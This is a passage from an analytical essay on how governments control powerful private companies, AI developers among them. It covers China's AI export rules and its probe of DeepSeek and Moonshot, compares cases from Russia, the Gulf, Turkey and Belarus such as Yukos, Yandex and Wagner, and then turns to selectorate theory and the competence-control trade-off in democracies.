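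The ministry immediately began requiring companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners, or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. This requirement applies until the final list takes effect, and its takeover provision would cover another case like Manus. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

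Officials had considered harsher measures. Reuters' sources said the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the best models, including open ones, in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai earlier in the summer. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could finance AI start-ups. They worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Analysts at the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing was trying to balance competitive models, security risks and controllability.

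Anyone abroad can download an open model for free, so the exemption for these models suggests that China has aims other than keeping technology from foreigners. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* gives several reasons why China supports them. Open models give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for and help make up for a shortage of computing power. They also let government, financial and military users run AI on classified data without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

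That last advantage applies to domestic suppliers too. If a ministry has its own copy of a model, the developer can't disable it during a dispute, although the ministry would still need someone to supply the next version. Open release therefore makes a company less able to threaten the state. There is no evidence that officials chose the policy for this reason, and it has a drawback for them, because citizens with enough computing power can also run an open model and remove its political restrictions.

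The October draft does not limit a company's size, its founder's public role or its reach inside China. It fits a national security motive much better than a regime survival one, though the specific security concern is unclear. In July, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether the discussion of export controls came from worry about unsafe AI or from fear that know-how would leak abroad. The draft provides some support for both explanations.

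### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models, accusing seven Chinese developers of "distillation", or using a stronger model's answers to train their own. It alleged that some had secretly forwarded their customers' questions to Claude and shown the customers its replies. The report led China's Cyberspace Administration to begin investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

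Officials visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and questioned executives and staff. They feared that sensitive military, police and business data had reached the United States, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The regulator can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court, but it had not decided on a penalty when the report appeared.

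According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic's report attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and just over 12 million to DeepSeek. The regulator summoned all seven companies but concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek rather than Alibaba, reportedly because of the examples that the report described in detail.

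If the regulator had wanted to weaken the most powerful company, it had a good excuse to pursue Alibaba. Concern about leaked data better explains its focus on the other two companies, if the most worrying examples involved their customers. But the regulator also gained a chance to inspect two young companies with large followings, and outsiders don't know what its staff asked. The Didi case began with a similar concern about foreign access to data and ended with a fine for many other violations. The regulator's motive will be easier to judge if it publishes a decision and limits it to the data that reached Anthropic.

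### Why has there been no campaign like that of 2020?

China needs its AI companies more than it needed online marketplaces. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017. Officials emphasise control when they feel technologically confident and the economy is strong, and growth when their confidence is low and the economy is weak. DeepSeek's success upset this pattern because leaders regained their confidence while the economy remained weak. The theory therefore gives no clear forecast, but a campaign that frightens investors does more harm when the economy is weak.

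Rivalry with the United States also affects Beijing's relationship with its AI companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry publicly defended the companies in October 2026. Meanwhile, contact between Chinese companies and American officials has become harder. Razdan's *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026) reported in July that several leading technology companies did not meet a visiting commission that advises the US Congress. It isn't clear whether Beijing told them to stay away or they decided themselves that a meeting would be unwise.

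The state also began regulating AI companies earlier in their development than it had the platforms. The rules on chatbots arrived within months of the first Chinese products, and companies had to accept them before offering chatbots to the public. This early control may have made a later campaign unnecessary, so the lack of one doesn't necessarily mean that the Party is unafraid of AI companies.

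No AI founder has challenged officials in public the way Jack Ma did in October 2020, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public. Founders may be silent because they are loyal, busy or afraid, and outsiders can't tell which. Competition also makes any one AI developer easier to replace than Alipay was in 2020.

AI companies could lose some of these advantages. Unlike Ant, most of them don't handle people's savings, but in January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen app to its shopping and payment services. Assistants like this could give one company the same combination of money, data and influence that the platforms had. Less than two years of leniency since DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 is also weak evidence that the Party will leave these companies alone, because the leaders tolerated the platforms for much longer than the AI companies have existed in their present form.

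## What do Russia, the Gulf monarchies, Turkey and Belarus add?

China's Communist Party has about 100 million members, so its leaders can place loyal people inside almost any large company. Few other rulers can do this. Vladimir Putin in Russia, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus rely more on courts and security services, and the Gulf monarchs rely on their families. If fear of rivals shapes how states treat companies, its effects should also be visible under these rulers.

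Most of the companies these governments moved against did not build AI. They sold oil, furniture or software, and one supplied soldiers. But for some of these conflicts, there is better evidence of motive than for China's crackdown, including a tribunal's findings and interviews with participants.

### Yukos and the oil company next door

In 2003 Yukos was Russia's largest oil company and produced over a million barrels a day, according to Mondaq, whose account favours the shareholders. Its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, financed opposition parties and complained to Putin at a televised meeting about official corruption. He was also discussing selling a large stake to an American oil company. Putin had already warned the oligarchs, businessmen who had grown rich from privatisation, not to meddle in politics, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kremlin owes shareholders of dismantled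 oil giant Yukos US$50 billion*.

Police arrested Khodorkovsky on 25 October 2003, and he spent a decade in prison. The state then billed Yukos around $27 billion in taxes, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The state auctioned the company's main production subsidiary, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Yukos went into liquidation in 2006.

In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's majority shareholders more than $50 billion. The tribunal called the auction "in effect a devious and calculated expropriation", according to the Irish Times' *$50bn award levied against Russia*. It also found that Russian courts had helped the government imprison a man who showed signs of becoming a political competitor. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Yukos Universal Limited (Isle of Man) v The Russian Federation*, Russia argued that Yukos and its officers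 had broken the law and that officials had followed normal practice, though it conceded that not everything in the investigation was pretty. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025.

The state's wish to own more oil may explain why both Yukos and Sibneft changed hands, but it doesn't explain why Yukos's owner went to prison. Sibneft had been about to merge with Yukos. When the state-owned gas company Gazprom took over Sibneft in 2005, it paid the main owner, Roman Abramovich, and his partners about $13 billion. Abramovich had stayed on good terms with the Kremlin.

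Russia's oil output grew by about 10% in 2003 but by only about 2% in 2005. The attack on Yukos, the country's fastest-growing large producer, probably contributed. Higher taxes and the exhaustion of easy gains from old Soviet wells would also have slowed growth.

### VKontakte and the owner who left

Pavel Durov's social network, VKontakte, was the largest in Russia. After the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, asked him to close groups that were organising protests. He refused. Two years later he also refused to hand over data on people who had used VKontakte to organise protests in Ukraine.

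Durov lost VKontakte through share sales rather than nationalisation. In April 2013 his two co-founders sold 48% of the company to an investment fund whose manager had links to the state oil industry. In January 2014 Durov sold his own 12% to an associate of Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire close to the Kremlin. In April 2014 he published the FSB's demands, the company dismissed him as chief executive, and he left Russia. By September 2014 Usmanov's internet company owned all of VKontakte.

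The FSB's requests are good evidence of a regime survival motive because they concerned people who might organise the masses. It is less clear who arranged the sales. Durov had also quarrelled with the investment fund over money and control, and shareholders with no political motive sometimes dismiss a difficult founder.

VKontakte remained Russia's largest social network, so the change of ownership did it little visible commercial harm. But Durov, its founder, took his skills with him and built Telegram, a messaging service the state did not control. Telegram passed a billion monthly users in 2025, and many Russians used it to read uncensored news.

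### Yandex and the price of keeping engineers

Yandex, which had about 60% of Russia's search market according to Fortune (2022), combined news, payments, taxis and personal data in one company. It now also builds AI models. In 2009 Yandex sold a golden share to the state bank Sberbank, which let the bank block anyone from accumulating a large stake. *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile* (Stanovaya, 2019) describes this as protection against a merger planned by Usmanov.

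By 2019 the security services no longer thought this was enough. Stanovaya, a political analyst, reports that they worried that a company with so much data on Russians was still not controlled by politically reliable people. A member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, which would have made it almost impossible for Yandex to operate in Russia.

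After negotiations with the presidential administration, Yandex created a foundation to hold the golden share. Meduza's *So we aren’t shaken* (2019) lists its powers:

- It could veto any purchase that gave one buyer 10% or more of the shares.
- It had to approve transfers of important intellectual property, changes to the rules on Russian users' data, and agreements with foreign governments.
- It nominated two of the twelve company directors.
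- In exceptional cases, such as a threat to national security, it could temporarily replace the head of Yandex.

Yandex held only three of the eleven seats on the foundation's board. The member of parliament withdrew his bill within hours of the announcement, and the share price rose by nearly 5%. Concern about American influence may have been sincere, since Yandex's parent company was Dutch and foreigners owned many of its shares. But Stanovaya also describes pressure that had little to do with foreign ownership, on Yandex's news service and on payment accounts used to raise money for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The central bank denied interfering with his fundraising.

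The compromise lasted until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Foreign investors wanted to leave, and thousands of engineers left the country. The Dutch parent then spent 18 months negotiating the sale of its Russian business. In August 2023 Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh, by then living in Israel, called the invasion "barbaric". Reuters interviewed nine people familiar with the talks (Cyprus Mail, 2024). Four of them said that some on the Russian side wanted to leave Volozh and the parent company with nothing, but that the state did not seize the business because it feared losing more skilled technology workers.

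This is unusually direct evidence that the risk of losing staff can protect a technology company from seizure. But the protection was incomplete, because the buyers agreed to pay only 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion) for a group worth nearly $30 billion before the war. The price included a compulsory discount of at least 50%, which the state imposed on foreign companies leaving Russia (The Moscow Times, 2024).

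Yandex managers would become the leading shareholders, with 35%. The other buyers included the oil company Lukoil and the businessman Pavel Prass, a longtime associate of Putin's friend Yury Kovalchuk. Another buyer, Alexander Chachava, had invested in start-ups with the son of Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's head of domestic policy, according to The Bell.

The state has kept control of Yandex through later changes in ownership. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that Chachava left the board in November 2026 after the European Union imposed sanctions on him. Another investor, who had acquired 6.8% of Yandex in summer 2025, had sold that stake by December 2026. None of these owners has Volozh's standing as a founder, so they probably worry the Kremlin less than he did.

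Yandex's revenue kept growing and was 12% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although spending on AI and other investments cut earnings from its personal services by 46%, according to CNews. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) describes a greater danger, the Ukrainian drone strikes on the company's data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026, which disrupted taxis, banking and some government services. These strikes and the wider war make it hard to isolate the effect of the new ownership.

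Yandex's Dutch parent kept several foreign businesses and renamed itself Nebius. According to its lawyers' announcement, *YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses* (Morgan Lewis, 2024), it wanted to become a leading provider of infrastructure to AI developers. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy at least $17.4 billion of computing capacity from it. Russia kept the search engine but lost people who could build AI data centres for the world market.

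### Wagner, the ruler's private army

Wagner is the closest modern case of a private organisation with its own armed force turning on a state that had relied on it. *After Prigozhin* (Giustozzi and Lewis, 2024) draws on 22 interviews, nine of them with current or former Wagner staff. It reports that Russian military intelligence founded the group in 2014, during the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg caterer who supplied food to the army, managed it.

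Prigozhin had the main resources of a rival power centre: experienced fighters, a network of hundreds of websites and influencers, and gold and diamond businesses in Africa. He also became famous in Russia when Wagner, with the help of recruited convicts, captured most of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in 2023. During the battle he publicly accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men.

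Yet Prigozhin's Wagner Group depended heavily on the state. After years of official denials, Putin admitted that the state had fully funded it. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reported that he put spending on pay and bonuses at 86.262 billion roubles, almost $1 billion, between May 2022 and May 2023. OCCRP's *Kremlin Confirms Putin's Meeting with Exiled Rebel Prigozhin* reported his claim that Prigozhin's catering company earned another 80 billion roubles from supplying the army over the same period.

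The immediate cause of the mutiny was an attempt to bring Wagner under control. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered members of all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused, because his men would then have answered to Shoigu. The interviews suggest that the ministry had decided in April or May to create a department for private military companies, and some sources said that Prigozhin was supposed to lead it. The order gave Prigozhin a reason to act while he still controlled Wagner, and a ruler who takes power away from any rival gradually creates the same incentive.

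On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin accused the army of shelling a Wagner camp and sent his men into Russia. By the next morning they had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, which helped direct the war in Ukraine. A column then drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft, killing their crews. Putin called the revolt treason in a televised speech. Euromaidan Press' *UK intel* (2024) reports a later UK intelligence estimate that more than 8,000 Wagner personnel took part, while Prigozhin had claimed 25,000.

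Prigozhin stopped the column about 200 kilometres from Moscow after Lukashenko brokered a deal under which he would move to Belarus and the authorities would drop the criminal case. No senior commander had publicly joined him, but few units had tried to stop his men, perhaps because they were waiting to see who would win.

Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin. If he was sincere, the mutiny was not a coup attempt by the usual definition. Putin still had little reason to feel safe, because an armed column was approaching Moscow.

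Putin at first treated the mutineers gently, and received Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin five days after the mutiny. On 23 August a plane crash killed Prigozhin and Dmitry Utkin, the intelligence officer whom Giustozzi and Lewis consider Wagner's real founder. They attribute the crash to a bomb and think the Russian authorities probably assassinated Prigozhin. The Kremlin denied responsibility.

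The Russian state quickly dismantled Wagner in Russia and Ukraine. It transferred the group's heavy weapons to the regular army and offered its men military contracts, according to The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Dismantles Wagner’s Empire, Foreign Asset Seizures More Likely* (2023). It also dissolved Prigozhin's media company. Two days after his plane crashed, Putin ordered members of volunteer units to swear allegiance to the state. According to the BBC's *A year after mutiny, Kremlin controls Wagner remnants*, UK officials believe that the National Guard, under Putin's former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, absorbed some Wagner units.

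Africa was more difficult, because the state wanted to remove Wagner's independence without losing influence there. The authorities froze Wagner's accounts, and for two months it couldn't pay its men in the Central African Republic. The defence ministry set up a replacement called Africa Corps, and charged Wagner for weapons and transport that it gave free to groups under its control.

The ministry also sent trusted men to run Prigozhin's foreign businesses. According to one interviewee, two paramilitary figures failed, and so did Arkady Rotenberg, a billionaire and old friend of Putin. The ministry sometimes had to rely on former Wagner managers, such as Dmitry Sytyi in the Central African Republic, because they had the local contacts. If the interviewees are right, this is a clear example of the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but many of them had worked for Wagner and had reason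 to portray it as irreplaceable.

The takeover was still incomplete in 2026. In Mali, Africa Corps officially began operations in June 2025 under the Kremlin's direct control, according to *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026), an Amnesty International article published by allAfrica. But Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026) reported that in the Central African Republic, the two groups had agreed that Sytyi's forces would keep their security and business contracts while Africa Corps reduced its presence in the capital.

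It is hard to tell whether Russian forces fight better or worse under the new arrangement. In July 2024, rebels in Mali reportedly killed as many as 84 Russians in one clash. New America's *The Wagner Group Legacy* counts these men as Africa Corps, but many had served in Wagner, and the formal handover came almost a year later.

Wagner's history suggests that paying for an organisation doesn't guarantee its obedience. A state that takes over an AI company may not be able to simply inherit its researchers' knowledge, just as Rotenberg could not simply inherit Prigozhin's African contacts. The comparison goes no further, because an AI company has no armed men.

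### The Riyadh Ritz-Carlton

In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had replaced his older cousin as heir to the throne five months earlier. The king put him in charge of a new anti-corruption committee on 4 November, and the arrests began within hours.

The detainees had several kinds of power. Prince Miteb bin Abdullah commanded the National Guard, the royal family's counterweight to the regular army, until the king dismissed him that day. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal was the kingdom's best-known investor. Waleed al-Ibrahim controlled MBC, the largest private broadcaster in the Arab world, and Bakr bin Laden led one of the region's largest construction companies.

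Most detainees paid for their release. In January 2018 the attorney general announced that the authorities had summoned 381 people, many of them only as witnesses. He said settlements would bring in more than 400 billion riyals ($106 billion) in cash, property and shares. The finance minister later put the amount collected in 2018 at about 50 billion riyals, so the announced total was probably too optimistic or the money was slow to arrive. Former detainees told journalists of physical abuse, which the government denied.

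The state took a majority of MBC but left Ibrahim as chairman, and acquired about 36% of the bin Laden company. Alwaleed kept his investment company, but in 2022 he sold about 17% of it for $1.5 billion to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs. The Saudi state thus combined partial nationalisation with control over owners who knew it could act against them.

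Corruption was common in Saudi Arabia, so the official reason was partly credible. But prosecutors published almost no evidence against individuals, and the crown prince's own spending escaped scrutiny. The dismissal of Miteb is the best evidence that fear was a motive, because a commander with tens of thousands of troops was dangerous whether or not he was corrupt. Money may have been enough of a motive for detaining the businessmen.

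The companies' later performance was mixed. MBC continued to operate and sold shares to the public at the end of 2023. The construction company struggled, but it had been in financial trouble since 2015.

### Keeping AI in the family

Gulf rulers have avoided a similar conflict with AI founders by placing their main AI companies inside the ruling circle from the start.

G42, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018, is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. Shareholders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, Tahnoon's investment group and the American firm Silver Lake. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat. The chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China and worked for an American software company before moving to the Emirates.

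Saudi Arabia's Humain is newer and even closer to the country's ruler. Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 as a Public Investment Fund (PIF) company and chairs it himself. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously built mobile networks in Japan and ran the digital business of Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

Both rulers hired an experienced manager from abroad and kept the chairmanship in the family. A foreign manager has no tribe, troops or popular following in the country, so he can be highly competent without becoming a plausible replacement for the ruler. Hiring such a manager may ease the loyalty–competence trade-off, though both countries also hire foreigners because they have too few specialists of their own.

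Neither company is a frontier AI developer in 2026, although both have released Arabic language models. They matter more as owners of data centres. G42 is building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other partners, and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Humain aims for almost two gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and in February 2026 it announced a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI.

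The Gulf companies' dependence on the United States limits how much power they give their rulers. In November 2025 Washington authorised each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments to reassure American officials. These rulers may worry more about a foreign government stopping the supply of chips than about any local entrepreneur.

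State ownership is also weak evidence that Gulf rulers feared private founders. Gulf states have long owned the biggest companies in oil, aviation and telecommunications, and few private investors in the region could pay for gigawatts of computing power. The choice of chairmen is better evidence, because a ruler who wanted only growth could have given the position to a professional manager.

Family control does not remove every rival. In Syria, Rifaat al-Asad challenged his own brother, Hafez, for power. Tahnoon, the UAE president's brother, oversees intelligence and hundreds of billions of dollars of state investments as well as AI, so he would be a formidable opponent if the two fell out, though there is no public sign that they have. In 2023 the president named his own son crown prince of Abu Dhabi and made Tahnoon a deputy ruler of the emirate. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince avoids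 the problem by chairing Humain himself.

### Turkey's seizures after a real coup attempt

In Turkey, a coup attempt led directly to the takeover of businesses. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army bombed parliament and tried to capture President Erdoğan. More than 240 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied ordering the attempt.

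Gülen's movement was Erdoğan's ally until they fell out in 2013. It had members in the police, the courts and the army, and supporters who owned schools, newspapers, a bank and many companies. A businessman who sympathised with Gülen could therefore be financing a network that also included officers, even if he knew nothing of their plans.

Courts appointed trustees to run the companies of suspected supporters. In September 2016 an emergency decree transferred these companies to the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, a state body that normally deals with failed banks. By August 2017 the fund controlled 965 companies with about 46,000 employees and assets of around 41 billion lira (almost $12 billion). An earlier decree, issued a week after the coup attempt, closed more than 1,000 private schools and 15 universities.

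The government had begun earlier with finance and media. It took over the movement's bank, Bank Asya, in 2015. That October, trustees seized the Koza İpek group, which owned gold mines and two television channels, and in March 2016 a court put the newspaper Zaman under trustees. The state took Boydak, one of the country's largest furniture makers, only after the coup attempt. This order fits the prediction that fearful rulers start with companies that can fund or organise their opponents. But the Boydak case shows that companies in other sectors can also be seized if their owners belong to a network the government opposes.

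Fear of powerful companies can't explain all of the seizures. The companies had an average of about 48 employees, and since a few groups were very large, most must have been smaller. A company that small is no danger to a president. Erdoğan may have feared the combined donations of many small businesses, or officials may have used the emergency to punish enemies and acquire assets. The coup attempt makes the fear credible, but it doesn't prove that every target was involved.

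The companies' later performance is difficult to judge. The fund reported rising sales and assets, but rapid inflation raised these figures for all Turkish companies. A useful comparison would match seized companies with similar ones that kept their owners.

### Belarus and the workers who could leave

Belarus had encouraged its technology industry for years. Companies in its Hi-Tech Park paid very little tax, and by 2020 the industry produced about 7% of the country's GDP. Lukashenko had tolerated it because it earned foreign currency and stayed out of politics.

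That changed with the presidential election of August 2020. Valery Tsepkalo, who had founded the park and run it for years, tried to stand against Lukashenko, but officials refused to register him and he fled. Programmers built a service called Golos, which more than a million people used to report how they had voted, many with photographs of their ballots. The results contradicted the official count, which gave Lukashenko 80%. Huge protests followed, and the state shut down most internet access for about three days.

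Mikita Mikado, a founder of the software company PandaDoc who lived in the United States, offered money and retraining to police officers who resigned rather than beat protesters. On 2 September officers raided the company's Minsk office and arrested four managers, whom they accused of embezzling public money. One of the managers spent almost a year in custody. The authorities also froze the company's accounts.

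The timing and the target make regime survival the best explanation. Mikado had tried to separate Lukashenko from the men who kept him in power, though he had not attempted a coup. The state could not arrest Mikado, so it arrested people it could reach.

Belarus did not nationalise its software industry, and it could not easily have done so because the industry's main assets were programmers, who could work from another country. PandaDoc moved its staff abroad, and a year later investors valued it at $1 billion. Other companies opened offices in Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine so that employees could leave.

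The industry as a whole did not shrink immediately. Exports of computer services rose to more than $3 billion in 2021. The largest losses came after Russia used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Foreign customers then avoided suppliers in Belarus, and the game developer Wargaming left. By 2023 the industry's share of GDP had fallen to roughly 5%. Repression probably made many workers more willing to leave, but the war contributed more to the decline.

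### Comparing the cases

| Case | Independent power | What set off state action | Instrument | Afterwards | Does it concern AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Oil wealth, support for opposition parties | Owner's political activity and talks with American buyers | Prison, tax claims, forced auction | State company grew; national output growth slowed | No |
| VKontakte | Largest social network | Refusal to block or identify protesters | Sale to Kremlin-friendly owners | Network stayed dominant; founder built Telegram abroad | No |
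| Yandex | Search, news, data | Fear of foreign influence, then the war | Golden share, then a discounted sale | Russian business grew; staff and foreign units left | Partly |
| Wagner | Fighters, media, foreign contracts | Refusal to sign army contracts, then mutiny | Frozen accounts, absorption into state forces | Fast takeover at home, slow in Africa | No |
| Ritz-Carlton detainees | Troops, money, media | New crown prince consolidating power | Detention and settlements | Mixed | No |
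| G42 and Humain | Little outside the ruling families | No conflict | State capital, ruling family as chairmen | Large data centres, no frontier models | Yes |
| Turkish companies | Ties to a movement inside the state | Split with Gülen, then the coup attempt | Trustees and a state fund | Unclear | No |
| Belarusian technology companies | Skills, money, tools for protesters | Disputed election and protests | Raids, arrests, frozen accounts | Companies and staff left, especially after 2022 | No |

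Only G42 and Humain were AI companies when the state decided how to control them, and neither has challenged its ruler. Russia's conflict with Yandex was more about news, data and foreign ownership than about AI. Any conclusion about how these rulers would treat a defiant AI company therefore rests on analogies.

The cases may also overstate the danger of defiance and its role in seizures. Journalists and courts record dramatic conflicts, but an owner who quietly does what the ruler wants leaves little evidence. Usmanov and Rotenberg kept large fortunes under Putin, and they appear here only because they were useful in bringing down someone else. States also seize companies that pose no political danger. In 2023, for example, Russia took control of the local businesses of the dairy group Danone and the brewer Carlsberg during its confrontation with the West.

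An invented example shows why the missing owners matter. Suppose a country has 100 rich owners, and 5 of them defy the ruler. Four of those 5 lose their companies, as do 19 of the 95 loyal owners. Defiance raises the risk from 20% to 80%, so the ruler clearly punishes it, yet 19 of the 23 seizures hit loyal owners for other reasons. Someone who had heard only of the 4 defiant owners would conclude that fear of rivals explained every seizure.

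In the Gulf, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Some would-be founders may never have started an AI company because the ruling families had already claimed the industry, and nobody can count these would-be founders.

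## Why might democracies control AI companies differently?

Putin and Lukashenko have no safe way to lose power. Egorov and Sonin define a democracy as a system in which people can regularly vote to replace the government, and a leader defeated in such a vote can usually leave office safely. Worldwide, about 8% of leaders who left office by regular means suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who lost office irregularly, for example in a coup.

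Leaders who expect a safe retirement may behave differently in office. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders make more concessions to avoid war when they would suffer less from losing office. If the same is true in domestic politics, an elected leader who expects a safe retirement has less to lose by tolerating a company that finances the opposition. This extends their argument to companies, which they did not study.

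### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed, explains differences between governments by the number of people a leader has to please. The selectorate consists of everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, but only a few hundred generals, officials and relatives in an autocracy.

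In Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a Harvard seminar, Bueno de Mesquita explained that a leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, which benefit only the coalition. Private goods become more expensive as the coalition grows.

For example, suppose a government can take $1 billion a year from an AI company and share it among its essential supporters, but the company's services then get worse, which costs every citizen $100. If the government has 1,000 essential supporters, each gains $1 million and loses $100. If it has 20 million, each gains only $50 and loses $100, so taking the money would harm the people the government needs to stay in power.

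Coalition size also affects loyalty. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a million eligible people, a supporter who defects to a challenger will probably be left out of the next coalition, while a voter who changes parties risks much less. In a review for the Independent Institute, Holcombe notes that autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, although democracies appear to offer their citizens more peace and prosperity.

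According to Bueno de Mesquita, successful coups and revolutions happen only in countries with fairly small coalitions. If he is right, the leader of an established democracy has little reason to fear that a rich company will back a coup. The theory doesn't depend on elected leaders being better people, since any leader would prefer a smaller coalition, which costs less to satisfy.

In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a serious flaw in the statistics behind the theory. Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy improves policy. The original analysis attributed all of their shared effect to coalition size. When they corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or changed direction. For example, the original analysis linked larger coalitions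 to higher government spending, but the corrected one linked them to lower spending.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises a different objection, that the theory's concepts fit autocracies poorly because many have no formal procedure that determines who rules.

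None of these tests concerned companies. But the dispute affects what to expect from leaders who weaken courts and newspapers while still needing millions of votes. If only coalition size matters, these leaders should treat companies much as before, but companies should lose protection if courts and newspapers have their own effects.

### What courts, legislatures and newspapers change

Independent courts can make a government keep its promises to a company's owner. An owner who loses a political fight in a democracy normally keeps his fortune and freedom, so he has less reason to support violence against the government. The government therefore has less reason to fear that he will.

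Property rights also make seizure less profitable. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. A president therefore can't raise quick money by nationalising a company, whereas insecure leaders in Mahdavi's account do this with oil.

A legislature can refuse to give a leader the money or legal powers he wants. In a federal country, state governments have their own laws, police and budgets, so a company that has lost the national government's favour may still find customers and allies among them. But each state may also regulate the company, which can add to its burdens. A free press makes private threats riskier for officials, because an executive who receives one can tell a journalist.

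### Reasons to restrain companies without fearing a coup

Elected governments still have reasons to resist private power, among them the wish to decide how the country uses force. Voters can dismiss a government that misuses its army, but not the board of the company that supplies the army's AI. A government may therefore object to a supplier's limits on military use, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, even if nobody suspects the supplier of disloyalty.

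Governments also worry about depending on a supplier they can't supervise, even one that poses no danger to the country's leader. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, describe the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme to build teams of networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, almost as a partner, and defence officials struggled to oversee the work, partly because the government had too few skilled staff. The Army restructured the programme several times before it was cancelled.

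A company can also gain too much influence over elections and lawmaking. It may finance candidates, draft bills, or threaten to withdraw a popular service if legislators pass a law it opposes. Cseres (2026), in the Hungarian article *A rendszerváltásnak a Gazdasági Versenyhivatalig is el kell érnie*, argues that competition authorities should limit concentrated economic power partly to stop it from becoming political power. Such limits protect voters' control over policy, whichever party is in office.

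Partisan advantage is a motive closer to regime survival. A president may punish a company because its owner gives money to the other party or because its chatbot criticises him. He is trying to stay in office, but he fears a lawful defeat. A leader worried about a coup would watch owners with friends in the army, while one worried about an election would watch owners who can pay for advertising and reach voters.

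### The competence–control trade-off

Johansen and Kruck's theory explains how a democracy can increase its control over private AI developers without seeing them as domestic rivals. A government wants the companies that develop its military technology to be competent. It also wants control, meaning that the companies don't neglect the work, or develop or use the technology in ways the government opposes, such as passing it to a foreign rival.

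A government can't maximise both AI companies' competence and its control over them. The most expert companies are the hardest to supervise, because officials know less than the people they supervise. Strict supervision also makes companies less useful, since it slows down their experts and may turn an inventive company into an ordinary defence contractor.

A capable vizier is dangerous because he may betray his ruler, but in Johansen and Kruck's theory a capable company is hard to control even if it has no political ambitions.

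Two pressures affect the government's choice. Fast technological change makes it need experts who can work freely, and strong competition with a foreign power makes it want firm command of the technology. If only technological change is fast, the government should rely on voluntary guidelines. If only foreign competition is strong, it should build its own expertise so that it doesn't need the companies. If both pressures are strong, it should use the companies but bind them with strict rules and penalties. If neither is strong, it can pool resources with them.

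Johansen and Kruck tested this on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main form of control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
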